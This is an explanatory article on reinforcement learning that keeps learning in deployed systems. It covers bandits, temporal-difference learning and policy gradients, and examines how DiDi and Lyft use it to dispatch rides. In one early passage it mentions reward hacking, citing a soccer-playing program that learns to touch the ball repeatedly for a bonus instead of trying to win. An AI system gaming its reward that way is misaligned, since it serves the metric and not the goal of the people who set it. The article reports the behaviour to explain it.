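# Reinforcement learning at run time in deployed systems: where it is justified, what it costs, and how it differs from training language models with it

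## What it means to choose actions by reinforcement learning at run time

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns which actions to take from the numerical rewards that follow them. The program adjusts after each reward, without being given the correct action or the rewards that other actions would have brought. Programs trained this way have beaten champions at Go and simulated motor racing, and companies have used the same methods to set prices and choose notifications.

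Most systems described as using RL, including nearly all language models trained with it, finish learning before release and then run unchanged. A few use run-time RL, which means they keep learning in service, using the rewards from their earlier choices to revise the rule that makes the next one. Run-time RL is less common than talk of "RL in production" suggests. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) looked for field applications outside games, robotics and language models and found that they were rare and that few were adequately documented.

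### States, actions, rewards and policies

For example, a phone app meant to get its user to walk more might choose between two actions at six every evening: sending a reminder or staying silent. The state is the information the app has when it decides, such as the weather, the day of the week, or whether it sent a reminder the evening before. The reward is 1 if the user goes for a walk within the hour and 0 if not. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. One possible policy is to send a reminder with probability 0.9 on dry evenings and 0.2 on wet ones.

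In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe similar apps, run by health researchers, that decide several times a day whether to send a health prompt to someone's phone. They point out that a badly prompted person may delete the app. A reward that counts only tonight's walk doesn't account for that risk. The system learns to increase the reward its designers chose, even when doing so doesn't achieve what they wanted. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, gives the example of a soccer-playing program that gets a bonus for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

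To take later evenings into account, RL works with the return, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Gazi and colleagues interpret it as the probability that the process continues after each evening. With γ = 0.9, it is as if the process had a 10% chance of stopping after each evening, so the app looks about 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 evenings ahead. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. If the app had accurate Q values for the best policy, it could just compare Q(s, send) with Q(s, silent) and choose the action with the larger value. Nearly all the difficulty is in estimating those values from experience.

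### Four arrangements that share a name

Suppose the company behind the app announces that it "uses RL in production". That could mean any of four things.

The app might run a frozen policy. Engineers trained it beforehand, on a simulator or old records, and its parameters do not change while it is in service. One example is the program that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo. Gazi and colleagues note that its developers trained it entirely in simulation and then deployed it as a fixed controller.

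The company might instead use batch updating, where the app collects live rewards for hours or days, then engineers train a new version of the policy on them and swap it in. Rawat describes a real system similar to the reminder app. On Facebook's Horizon platform, a learned policy decided whether to send or drop each notification, and engineers retrained it daily on the data it had generated.

In run-time RL, the system learns without waiting for a new version. Whether someone walks tonight changes the numbers used to choose tomorrow's action. Rawat's survey includes a hotel pricing system that updated its Q values during live operation, after each completed episode (one full run of decisions).

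Finally, the app might search, using a model of how the user responds. It could simulate the next ten evenings under many plans, compare the predicted walks and take the first action of the best plan. Murphy calls this decision-time planning. AlphaZero, the game-playing program from Google's DeepMind, combines it with a trained network. At each move it simulates many continuations, keeps a running average of how each candidate move turns out, and plays a move that did well. Searching during a match doesn't change the network's parameters. The running averages do improve with every simulation, which resembles learning, but the rewards in them come from the model.

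We can tell the four apart by asking whether cutting off the reward signal would change their later choices, and how soon.

| Arrangement | Effect of cutting off live rewards |
|---|---|
| Frozen policy | None |
| Batch updating | None until the next swap, hours or days later |
| Run-time RL | From the next decision, or the next few |
| Search with a fixed model | None |

In this test, one should cut only the feed to the update step and leave the policy's inputs alone. A frozen policy may take "did the user walk yesterday?" as part of its state, so unplugging the step counter would change its behaviour even though it was not learning. A planner may use a model that engineers keep refitting to live data. Cutting the data used for refitting does change the planner's choices, and the learning happens in the model.

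For practical purposes, a system learns, rather than merely having a memory, if it stores estimates of what its actions yield and revises them using rewards from its own choices. This distinction seems to disappear under Gazi and colleagues' definition of a policy, which is so broad that a policy may depend on the entire history of states, actions and rewards. Under that definition, a learning algorithm is itself one fixed rule applied to an ever longer history.

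Batch updating and run-time RL differ in degree. An engineer can shorten the time between batch updates from a day to an hour to a minute, but this leaves less time to inspect each new version before it reaches users.

In the research literature, Rawat explains, "online" RL means only that the learner generates new experience as it learns, almost always in a simulator. A method called "online" may therefore never have run in a deployed system.

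### A bandit rule

The simplest RL problem has several actions, each with an unknown average reward, and no states that matter, because the program's choices don't affect which actions and rewards are available later. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". For now, we can treat the reminder app as a bandit with two arms, one for each action.

Thompson sampling is one of the oldest solutions. It dates from 1933, when its inventor proposed it for dividing patients between two treatments, and Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, set it out for rewards of 0 or 1. For each action the program keeps two counts, α and β, both starting at 1. After taking an action and seeing reward r, it updates that action's counts:

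(α, β) ← (α + r, β + 1 − r)

So a success turns (1, 1) into (1 + 1, 1 + 1 − 1) = (2, 1). The two counts define a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each success rate is. Its mean is α/(α + β), which here has risen from 0.5 to 0.67, and the curve narrows as the counts grow. To choose an action, the program draws one random number from each action's curve and takes the action with the highest draw. Draws for a well-tried action stay close to its mean, while draws for an action with little data vary widely and are occasionally high enough for the program to try it.

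An upper confidence bound does a similar job without randomness. The program adds a bonus to each action's average reward and takes the highest total:

score(a) = average reward of a + c √(ln N / N(a))

N is the number of decisions so far, N(a) is the number of times the app chose action a, and c sets the size of the bonus. Suppose the app has sent 6 reminders, 5 of which were followed by a walk, and stayed silent 4 times, 2 of which were followed by a walk. With c = 1, sending scores 0.83 + √(2.30/6) = 1.45 and silence scores 0.50 + √(2.30/4) = 1.26. Silence gets the larger bonus because it has been tried less, but sending still has the higher total, so the app sends a reminder.

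### Ten evenings by hand

Suppose the user walks on 80% of evenings with a reminder and 60% without one, but the app has no access to these figures. The draws and walks below are invented, but the counts are calculated exactly from them. Each cell under "Send" and "Silent" gives the counts before the choice, then the mean.

| Evening | Send | Silent | Draws (send, silent) | Choice | Walk | Total regret |
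|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) 0.50 | (1, 1) 0.50 | 0.41, 0.66 | silent | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | (1, 1) 0.50 | (2, 1) 0.67 | 0.35, 0.72 | silent | 1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | (1, 1) 0.50 | (3, 1) 0.75 | 0.83, 0.64 | send | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | (1, 2) 0.33 | (3, 1) 0.75 | 0.22, 0.79 | silent | 0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | (1, 2) 0.33 | (3, 2) 0.60 | 0.70, 0.55 | send | 1 | 0.6 |
| 6 | (2, 2) 0.50 | (3, 2) 0.60 | 0.62, 0.48 | send | 1 | 0.6 |
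| 7 | (3, 2) 0.60 | (3, 2) 0.60 | 0.71, 0.52 | send | 1 | 0.6 |
| 8 | (4, 2) 0.67 | (3, 2) 0.60 | 0.58, 0.69 | silent | 0 | 0.8 |
| 9 | (4, 2) 0.67 | (3, 3) 0.50 | 0.74, 0.45 | send | 1 | 0.8 |
| 10 | (5, 2) 0.71 | (3, 3) 0.50 | 0.68, 0.57 | send | 1 | 0.8 |

The user takes seven walks. The counts are then (6, 2) for sending, with a mean of 0.75, and (3, 3) for silence, with a mean of 0.50.

On evening 3, the app sends a reminder even though silence has worked both times and looks clearly better, at 0.75 against 0.50. This is exploration, which means taking an action that does not currently look best in order to learn what it yields. By the app's own estimates, the choice gives up 0.25 of a walk, and the user happens to stay on the sofa. The app explores again on evenings 5, 6 and 8, giving up an estimated 0.27, 0.10 and 0.07 of a walk. In total, it gives up about 0.68 of a walk for information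 that can only help later.

Exploration is worthwhile because a greedy rule, which always takes the action with the higher mean, can get stuck on the worse action. After evening 2, the greedy app stays silent for as long as silence has more successes than failures on record. Silence has a true success rate of 60%, so its record tends to improve, and the chance that it ever falls back to even is (0.4/0.6)² = 4/9. In the other five cases out of nine, the app never sends a reminder and never finds out that reminders work, so it loses an average of 0.2 of a walk every evening, or 73 walks a year.

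Russo and colleagues found the same problem in simulation. They tested the greedy rule and Thompson sampling on three actions with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, running each rule 10,000 times for 1,000 rounds. The greedy rule often settled permanently on a worse action. By the end, Thompson sampling was choosing the best action in the vast majority of runs.

The last column of the table shows regret, the usual measure of what learning costs. For one round, regret is the average reward of the best action minus the average reward of the action taken:

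regret = max θ − θ(action taken)

where θ is an action's true success rate. Silence costs 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 each time, and four silent evenings make 0.8. Note that regret and the price of exploration fall on different evenings. On evenings 3, 5 and 6 the app made what looked like a sacrifice and incurred no regret at all, because sending really was better. On evenings 2 and 4 it took the action that looked best and was wrong. Only on evening 8 did it explore and lose by it.

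Only someone who already knows the true rates can fill in that column. As Gazi and colleagues stress, nobody can observe true regret in a live deployment, because computing it requires knowing the value of the best policy, so teams that run these systems have to judge them some other way.

How a program explores also matters. The crudest method, ε-greedy, takes a random action some fixed fraction of the time. Russo and colleagues show how this wastes trials, using an example with three actions. Two have had 1,000 trials each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third has had five trials with two successes. When ε-greedy explores, it tries the 400-success action as often as the barely tested one, although the 400-success action has practically no chance of being best. Thompson sampling would choose the three actions with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, in that order. In the reminder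 app, Thompson sampling also explores less over time without anyone adjusting it. The chance of taking the worse-looking action falls from 25% on evening 3 to about 15% by evening 11.

### When today's action changes tomorrow's state

The ten evenings rested on a convenient assumption, that a reminder leaves the user in the same mood as before. Drop it. Say that a reminder leaves the user annoyed the next evening, and that an evening of silence leaves the user rested. The chances of a walk are now these:

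| State | Send | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Rested | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Annoyed | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A contextual bandit takes the state into account but treats each choice as affecting only the immediate reward. On this problem, it correctly learns that sending earns more immediate reward than staying silent, whether the user is rested or annoyed, so it sends every evening. The user is then permanently annoyed and walks 40% of the time, compared with 60% if the app never sent anything.

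Each of the bandit's comparisons was correct, but the resulting policy is worse than never sending reminders because it ignores how a reminder affects the next day. Reminding a rested user adds 0.2 of a walk tonight but loses 0.4 tomorrow, because the user starts tomorrow annoyed. If tomorrow counts more than half as much as today (γ above 0.5), it is better not to remind this user.

This is a sequential problem, called a Markov decision process, in which the action affects both the reward and the next state. The hard part is working out which earlier action deserves credit or blame for a later reward. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, called this temporal credit assignment and considered it the biggest problem a reinforcement learning program faces.

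Treating a sequential problem as a bandit is sometimes reasonable. Bandits need far less data, and when each decision has little effect on later ones, a bandit may do better in practice than a method that tries to estimate that effect. But the assumption that the effect is small needs to be checked empirically.

### The temporal-difference update

One answer to credit assignment is to let each state's value absorb some of the value of the state that follows it. Temporal-difference learning, which Kaelbling and colleagues trace to work by Richard Sutton in 1988, does this after every step:

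V(s) ← V(s) + η [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the next state and η is a step size. The bracket holds the surprise, meaning the reward just received plus the discounted value of where things now stand, minus what the old estimate predicted. Suppose the app currently has V(rested) = 6.0 and V(annoyed) = 5.0, with γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1. It sends a reminder to a rested user, who goes for a walk. Then

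V(rested) ← 6.0 + 0.1 × [1 + 0.9 × 5.0 − 6.0] = 5.95

The estimate went down even though the reminder worked, because the reward of 1 did not make up for leaving the user annoyed. A bandit rule would have recorded a success, because it counts only the immediate reward.

The update suits a live system because it needs only one transition and a little arithmetic. Waiting for the whole sequence to finish and averaging complete returns is slower and noisier. The update's weakness is that it moves one estimate towards another estimate. With a separate table entry for every state, it converges to the right values under suitable conditions, but Murphy warns that it may diverge when a neural network replaces the table. Divergence is a serious problem in a system that updates itself unattended.

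### The policy gradient

Value methods estimate what actions are worth and derive a policy from the estimates. Policy-gradient methods leave out that step and adjust the policy's own parameters, making an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. The basic version, REINFORCE, is

θ ← θ + η G ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took, θ now stands for the policy's parameters, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move them to make that action more likely. For a longer sequence the program adds up one such term per decision, each with the return from that decision onwards.

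Let the app have one parameter and send with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 that probability is 0.5, and after a reminder the gradient works out as 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the user walks (G = 1) and η = 0.2, then

θ ← 0 + 0.2 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.1

and the chance of sending rises from 0.500 to 0.525.

If the app had stayed silent and the user had walked anyway, the same formula would have made silence more likely by the same amount. Over many evenings the updates reflect the difference between 0.8 and 0.6, but any single update is mostly noise. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from G, such as the average reward so far. With a baseline of 0.7, a reminder followed by a walk moves θ up by 0.03, and a reminder followed by no walk moves it down by 0.07. Actor-critic methods use a learned value function as the baseline and so combine the policy gradient with the temporal-difference update.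 The policy gradient suits policies that are large neural networks, and most RL training of language models uses it.

### On-policy and off-policy data

All of these rules need data, and it matters which policy produced the data. Data are on-policy if they come from the policy being trained and off-policy if they come from a different one, such as last month's version or a hand-written rule.

SARSA and Q-learning both update Q values by temporal differences, but they use different targets. Suppose the app sends a reminder and the user walks but is left annoyed, and the current estimates are Q(annoyed, silent) = 5 and Q(annoyed, send) = 4. The next evening, the app explores by sending another reminder. SARSA, an on-policy method, uses the action the policy took, so its target is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. Q-learning, an off-policy method, uses the action with the highest estimate, whatever the policy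 did, so its target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. SARSA therefore estimates the value of the policy in use, including its exploratory mistakes, while Q-learning estimates the value of acting as well as possible from then on.

This lets Q-learning use data from older versions of a policy or from the logs of a system that never used RL, as Murphy notes. That is a large advantage for a company that has years of logs and does not want to experiment on its customers. By contrast, the plain policy gradient formula holds only for actions sampled from the current policy, so the old data are slightly stale after each update. Reusing them requires a correction based on the recorded probability of each past choice (its propensity).

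The four arrangements also differ in how closely their training data match their own behaviour. A run-time learner uses mostly data from its own recent choices. In batch updating, each version is trained on data produced by the previous one, and the mismatch between those data and the new version's behaviour is small if the two versions are similar. A frozen policy trained on an older system's logs may have been trained on no data about the consequences of its own behaviour.

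No correction can supply outcomes that nobody recorded. If the old system never sent a reminder on a Sunday, its logs contain nothing about Sunday reminders. An algorithm that learns only from those logs can assign them an unrealistically high value, as Rawat points out, because the logs contain no poor results to lower the estimate. A run-time learner that made the same overestimate would send the reminder, which would annoy one user, and then correct the estimate from the result.

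## Matching drivers to riders at DiDi and Lyft

In late 2021, the ride-hailing companies Lyft and DiDi began using run-time RL to help match drivers to passengers. Lyft, which operates in North America, launched its system in all its markets, while the Chinese company DiDi launched one in a major city in its international business. Each company called its system the first of its kind. Both systems learn a value function, which estimates how much a free driver in a given place can expect to earn from then on. A conventional optimisation algorithm then uses those estimates to make the matches.

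### Why each match affects later ones

The simplest way to dispatch is to send the nearest free driver. In *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, written mostly by Lyft staff, Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023) explain that this can go wrong when free drivers are scarce, because the nearest one may be far away. The long drive to the pickup takes time the driver could have spent carrying another rider, so free drivers become scarcer and pickups get even longer.

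Where the trip ends also matters. A driver who takes a passenger to a quiet suburb may have to wait there for the next one, while a driver who goes to an airport that is short of cars will probably find another passenger at once. The nearest-driver rule ignores this, much as the bandit in the reminder example ignored the user's mood the next evening.

Waiting a little before matching helps with part of the problem. In an example from Azagirre and colleagues, Rider 1 is two minutes from Driver B and three minutes from Driver A. Under the nearest-driver rule, the platform sends Driver B. A minute later Rider 2 appears, five minutes from Driver B and ten from Driver A, and has to take Driver A. The pickups total 12 minutes. If the platform had waited for both requests, it could have sent Driver A to Rider 1 and Driver B to Rider 2, for a total of 8 minutes.

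Platforms therefore collect requests for a few seconds, give every feasible driver-rider pair a weight, and run a solver that finds the set of pairs with the highest total weight, using each driver and each rider at most once. The Hungarian algorithm, published in 1955, solves this problem exactly. But if the weights contain only fares or pickup distances, the solver still doesn't account for what happens after the current batch.

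RL can supply the missing part of the weight. *RideGym* (2026), a paper on simulating ride-sharing systems, says that Xu and colleagues were the first to do this at scale, and that many later systems have also learned a value and then matched. Rawat notes that an earlier DiDi system, which also used a table of values, ran in more than twenty cities. Such systems learned their values from historical trips, and Azagirre and colleagues say the values then stayed fixed for an extended period, such as a week.

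This division of labour also makes the learning problem small enough to solve. A program that learned to dispatch a whole city would have to compare an enormous number of possible sets of matches. Both companies instead model one driver at a time, use the same value function for all drivers, and use the solver to coordinate them.

### DiDi's table of location values

*Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes DiDi's algorithm in full. The algorithm divides the city into small cells and keeps an estimate, V(s), of the value of having a free driver in each cell s. All the estimates start at zero. Time of day is not an input to V, so the estimates follow the daily cycle only because the algorithm keeps updating them.

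After an assignment, the algorithm updates the value of the driver's current cell with a variant of the temporal-difference rule:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [p(r + γV(s′)) + (1 − p)γV(s) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the passenger's destination, r is the fare and p is the probability that the trip goes ahead. The driver may decline or the passenger may cancel, so DiDi's version averages two outcomes, whereas the ordinary rule would assume that the trip goes ahead. The driver earns the fare and moves to s′ with probability p, or earns nothing and stays put with probability 1 − p.

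The algorithm updates before anyone has moved, using a value of p from a separate classifier trained on past trips. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues considered the more natural approach of waiting to see which of the two happened, but it would have required a fast and reliable feed of the result of every assignment, which was hard to build at DiDi's scale.

The fare in the formula is also an estimate of a kind. DiDi's prices include temporary discounts and surcharges, and the designers did not want the table to learn that a district was valuable because of a promotion. They replaced each fare with a running average for the cell where the trip starts:

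S ← βS + (1 − β) × fare

With β = 0.9 and an average of 12, a single half-price trip at 6 lowers the average only to 11.4.

For example, suppose a free driver is in cell A, with a value of 20, and gets a request to go to cell B, with a value of 30. The smoothed fare is 10 and the classifier puts the chance of completion at 80%. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, which are chosen for easy arithmetic,

V(A) ← 20 + 0.1 × [0.8 × (10 + 27) + 0.2 × 18 − 20] = 21.32

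If the algorithm had treated the trip as certain, the new value would have been 21.70. A driver left without a match also produces an update, with no fare and no change of cell. That lowers V(A) from 20 to 19.8. Cells where drivers sit waiting therefore lose value, and cells whose trips pay well or lead to good places gain it. (The real system doesn't use one fixed step size. It adjusts the step for each cell with Adam, a standard optimisation method.)

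### From values to a match

The weight of a driver-rider pair joins the fare, the change in the driver's position and a penalty:

weight = p × [w₁ × fare + w₂ × (γV(s′) − V(s)) − w₃ × penalty]

The penalty can be anything the business wants to discourage, such as a long pickup. Before adding the three terms, the algorithm converts each to a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how high it is compared with recent cases. It subtracts a running mean, divides by a running measure of spread, and passes the result through an S-shaped function. Engineers can then set w₁, w₂ and w₃ without worrying about currencies or units.

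Suppose one rider wants to go to cell B, and two drivers are free. The nearer driver is in a busy cell and the farther one is in a quiet cell. The figures are invented. The weights are 0.4 for the fare, 0.6 for the change in value and 0.2 for the penalty.

| | Near driver | Far driver |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the rider | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Value of the driver's current cell | 26 | 10 |
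| Change in value, γV(s′) − V(s) | 27 − 26 = 1 | 27 − 10 = 17 |
| Change in value, standardised | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Pickup penalty, standardised | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Fare, standardised | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance that the trip goes ahead | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The two weights are

near: 0.90 × (0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.38 − 0.2 × 0.27) = 0.34

far: 0.80 × (0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.82 − 0.2 × 0.62) = 0.45

The system sends the far driver. The fare and destination are the same for both drivers, so the choice depends mainly on the area each would leave. The near driver is already in a good area and can expect another request soon, while the far driver gains a lot by moving. The rider waits three minutes longer as a result.

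With more than one rider, a rider may not get the driver with the higher weight. If a second request has a weight of 0.30 for the near driver and 0.45 for the far one, sending the far driver to the first rider and the near driver to the second gives a total of 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75. The opposite assignment gives 0.34 + 0.45 = 0.79, so the solver chooses it and the first rider gets the near driver.

DiDi tuned the weights separately for two cities by testing many settings in a simulator. In one city, the weight on the fare fell from 0.43 at the start of the day to 0.01 at the end, while the weight on future value rose from 0.57 to 0.99. In the other city, the fare weight fell from 0.76 to 0.19. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues explain that the fare gets more weight early in the day because the table is based on few trips then and is not yet reliable. In the example above, putting all the weight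 on the fare would give the near driver 0.40 and the far driver 0.30, so an early-morning rider would get the near driver.

### What ran in service

The deployed system matches drivers and riders every two seconds and updates its values every ten, using the assignments from the five rounds in between. Engineers separated the two jobs because matching has to be fast, since a waiting rider may cancel, while the updates have to handle a lot of data but can run a few seconds later. It makes sense to call this run-time RL, although the ten-second delay technically makes it a very short form of batch updating, because each update affects the next round of matches and no new version goes through training and inspection.

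DiDi designed a bandit that would remove unpromising driver-rider pairs before each round of matching, but it never ran at full scale. Its 41 arms were minimum completion probabilities between 0 and 0.3. Every minute, it would measure the share of requests across the city that drivers had accepted and completed, then choose a new minimum using an upper confidence bound that gave less weight to older results. The bandit worked in simulation, but the production infrastructure had no simple way to fetch the city-wide figures in near real time.

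This omission matters because the bandit was the only part of the published algorithm that learned from whether trips went ahead. Without it, the system still learns from live requests, fares and idle drivers, but it uses only a forecast of whether each trip will be completed. If the classifier overestimates the completion rate in one district, the table will overvalue trips that start there, and later updates will repeat the error. The reminder app in the previous section would have received data on failed reminders, but DiDi's table receives none on cancellations.

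The matching also involves no deliberate exploration. It probably needs little, because passengers' trips take drivers all over the city, which supplies data on most cells.

### Testing by turns

Dispatch teams test a new algorithm by switching the whole city back and forth between it and the old one, then comparing the periods. The usual test, giving the new algorithm to a random half of users, doesn't work for dispatch because both halves share the same drivers. As Azagirre and colleagues point out, if the new algorithm spreads drivers better across the city, riders in the other half benefit too, and the measured difference shrinks.

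DiDi did this for two weeks in five cities, alternating every three hours between a limited version of the new algorithm and its standard short-sighted one. The table shows the percentage differences.

| City | Driver income | Completion rate | Answer rate | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | +1.977 | +0.260 | +0.087 | 4.46 million |
| II | +1.255 | +0.680 | +0.530 | 6.08 million |
| IV | +0.279 | +0.453 | +0.455 | 1.04 million |
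| V | −0.739 | −0.822 | −0.867 | 0.47 million |
| VI | +0.145 | −1.102 | −0.300 | 0.19 million |
| Average, weighted by calls | +1.342 | +0.422 | +0.296 | |

The headline figure of 1.342% mostly reflects two large cities, which supplied 86% of the calls. A simple average over the five cities is only 0.58%. In the two smallest cities, income was flat or lower and completion rates fell. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these figures, so it is hard to say whether the small losses are real. They suggest that short-sighted matching is already efficient when drivers and requests are sparse, which seems plausible because the values can't change the match when only one driver is within reach.

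DiDi's three-hour periods may also understate the gain. Lyft found that most of its measures took two to three hours to settle after it switched on its own learned values, because the algorithm can move a driver only when a passenger is going the right way. If DiDi's cities behaved similarly, the new algorithm spent most of each period working with drivers that the old one had placed, and the old one started each period with drivers that the new one had placed.

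After the test, DiDi launched the algorithm in one major city in late December 2021 and estimated an improvement of about 5.3%. The algorithm now ran all the time, so there were no control periods for comparison. The team combined data from 36 other cities still using the old algorithm to estimate how the launch city would have performed without the change.

This is weaker evidence than the alternating test, even though the number is larger. It comes from one city over a short period, and the launch fell around the year-end holidays, when demand is unusual. Anything else that changed in the city then would look like an effect of the algorithm. The measure is an undisclosed mixture of performance figures, so it isn't clear what rose by 5.3%, and the number can't be compared directly with the 1.342% rise in income. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues attribute the gap partly to long-term benefits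 that alternating tests miss, but they accept that seasonal changes may have contributed.

### Lyft's version

Lyft's value function estimates how much money a free driver will earn over the following hours. In an example from Azagirre and colleagues, two drivers start in Oakland at 7 am, and one earns $300 before logging off while the other earns $150. The value of being free in Oakland at 7 am is the average, $225.

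Lyft's estimate uses more inputs than DiDi's. It adds up learned numbers for the area, the time and the type of vehicle, and for combinations of these. The estimate for an area with few trips can therefore draw on data from surrounding areas, whereas that area's entry in a plain table would barely change. The team considered neural networks but decided that they were not transparent enough for such a critical component.

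The weight of a pair is the expected fare plus the change in the driver's value, reduced by the chance of cancellation:

weight = r + (1 − p)(γᵈV(s′) − V(s))

In this formula, p is the probability of cancellation and d is the length of the trip. Raising γ to the power d accounts for the fact that a long trip delays the driver's later earnings more than a short one, which DiDi's formula doesn't do. Lyft's weights are all in dollars, and fares and future value aren't weighted separately.

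Lyft updates the values in real time, as each round of matching produces new data. If a driver stays idle, the update treats the wait as a four-second trip with no fare.

The project began in early 2020, when the pandemic had disrupted supply and demand, and took nearly two years to launch. An early version left out some details of the marketplace and recommended poor matches in a significant number of cases. The real system must handle cancellations, drivers who switch riders before pickup, and drivers who receive their next match before finishing a trip.

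Evaluation was the hardest part. Lyft switched the algorithm on and off for about a month in all its markets. Each period had to be longer than four hours because drivers were slow to settle after a switch. Within each pair of neighbouring periods, Lyft randomly chose which one got the new algorithm. The following week it reversed every assignment, so that the old and new algorithms were each tested at the same times of the week, such as a busy Monday morning. It also discarded the data from just before and after each switch.

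During the experiment, the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%. This is a relative change, and Azagirre and colleagues don't give the starting rate, so readers can't calculate how many riders were affected. Rider cancellations fell by 3% and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Using internal models that it has not published, Lyft estimated that these changes would mean millions of extra rides and more than $30 million a year in additional revenue. Still, the test was more carefully designed than DiDi's, and both riders and drivers appear to have gained.

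### Live values against values learned from history

Neither live test shows that learning during deployment was worthwhile. Both companies compared their new system with short-sighted matching, so the results support using estimates of future value but don't show whether the system had to keep learning them in service. A table of values trained on last month's trips might have produced much of the same gain.

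In the most direct comparison, Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues used DiDi's simulator to run three methods on three days of real data from each of three cities. The first was their full algorithm. The second was an older DiDi method that also learned its values live but lacked most of the later refinements. The third was a neural network trained on historical trips and left unchanged during the day. The table shows each method's percentage gain in driver income over matching that minimises pickup distance, and how much that gain varied between days.

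| City | Live values, full algorithm | Live values, older method | Values from history |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4.28 ± 0.45 | 4.02 ± 0.51 | 2.94 ± 0.51 |
| II | 1.36 ± 0.28 | 1.96 ± 0.27 | 1.53 ± 0.31 |
| III | 4.20 ± 0.54 | 2.88 ± 0.33 | 3.11 ± 0.75 |

The full algorithm beats the historical values in two of the three cities. But it also had tuned weights and the bandit that DiDi could not deploy, so some of its lead may not come from live learning. The older method is a fairer comparison. It clearly beats the historical values in City I, but the ranges overlap in the other two cities. Three days per city is also very little data.

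Historical values have an advantage at the start of the day, when a live table is nearly empty. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues think this is why the network did relatively well in City II, where passengers often cancel and early mistakes do a lot of harm. To address this, the designers of the older method had mixed its live values with the network's from time to time. The 2022 team dropped the mixing because it was hard to do well at scale and because they wanted a system whose values needed no offline training.

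Lyft's evidence suggests that live learning should help most in unusual periods. In one San Francisco neighbourhood, the learned values followed a regular daily and weekly pattern, which a table of hourly values from past weeks could reproduce without live learning. Such a table would do worse in a case like Miami at New Year, where the live values matched the previous week's until New Year's Eve, stayed higher for several days while drivers were scarce, and then came back down. Azagirre and colleagues don't say how much of Lyft's overall gain came from periods like this one, a figure that would do much to show whether live learning is needed.

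The case for including future values in the matching weights is good, at least in large cities. There is also a reasonable case for learning those values live, but it rests mostly on a small simulation and an argument about unusual days.

### Published work since 2025

DiDi's recent papers describe systems that learn before release. *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the predictions, the weights and the solver with a single neural network. The network picks one driver-rider pair at a time and rules out every other pair that involves the same driver or rider. It learned mainly by imitating past matches that ended in completed trips, which is supervised learning, not RL. In a 14-day test in three cities that alternated hourly between the network and DiDi's existing pipeline, the completion rate was 3.86% higher and driver income 2.99% higher with the network. If the network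 fails or takes too long, the old pipeline takes over.

In the same paper, Liu and colleagues replayed historical requests from three cities and found that the 2022 algorithm did slightly worse than DiDi's current pipeline, which combines separate predictions through a hand-written formula and then runs the Hungarian algorithm. Completion rates were 0.48% to 0.71% lower. This doesn't show that live learning has failed in general. The cities were small, with about 3,000 to 11,000 completed trips a day, and the 2022 test had already found no clear benefit in places with 14,000 to 34,000 calls a day. The team that ran the comparison also has a rival method. Liu and colleagues list "future value" among the signals dispatch must consider, but they don't say how DiDi calculates it or whether a live table still runs anywhere.

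In Brazil, DiDi also uses a learned policy to decide whether to hold back a possible match for a few seconds in case a better one appears. *EXHOLD* (Liu, Wan and Lu, 2026) describes a contextual bandit that sorts each driver-rider pair into one of four tiers, and a separate table that converts the tier into a delay of up to 30 seconds. The bandit learned its sorting rule in a simulator, not from live matches, and DiDi recalculates the delays once a week from the previous seven days of logs. In a 21-day test in five cities, driver income was 0.50% higher than under the previous hand-set thresholds. When the team instead held every pair in the worst tier for 30 seconds, income fell by 3.30%.

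*ALIGN-HOLD* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) followed within months. It kept the bandit and the table of delays but replaced the hand-written reward with a model trained on pairs of similar situations. In one such pair, a request first failed with one driver and then succeeded with another, and the model learned to score the successful match higher. The model then supplied the rewards while the bandit trained in the simulator. Driver income rose by a further 0.64% in a 28-day test that ended in June 2026, and the system now serves DiDi's Brazilian market. All the learning happens offline, so engineers can check each new version before release and return to an old one if the new one causes problems.

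The two Brazilian tests alternated between policies about every 30 minutes, much more often than the earlier dispatch tests. Frequent switching is less of a problem here because a delay of a few seconds mainly affects the current request. It would be a poor way to measure whether an algorithm gradually moves drivers to better places.

Lyft's recent papers concern a different change, which is offering one ride to several drivers at once. Drivers often ignore or reject offers, and under the old system the rider then had to wait for a later round of matching. *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II* (Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulations based on Lyft's data, the change shortened the wait for a match and increased the number of completed matches. However, it also makes the optimisation harder. Offering each ride to one driver had been an ordinary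 matching problem, which a solver could handle quickly. The companion paper, *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft I* (Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues, 2026), proves that choosing the best groups of drivers to notify is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time.

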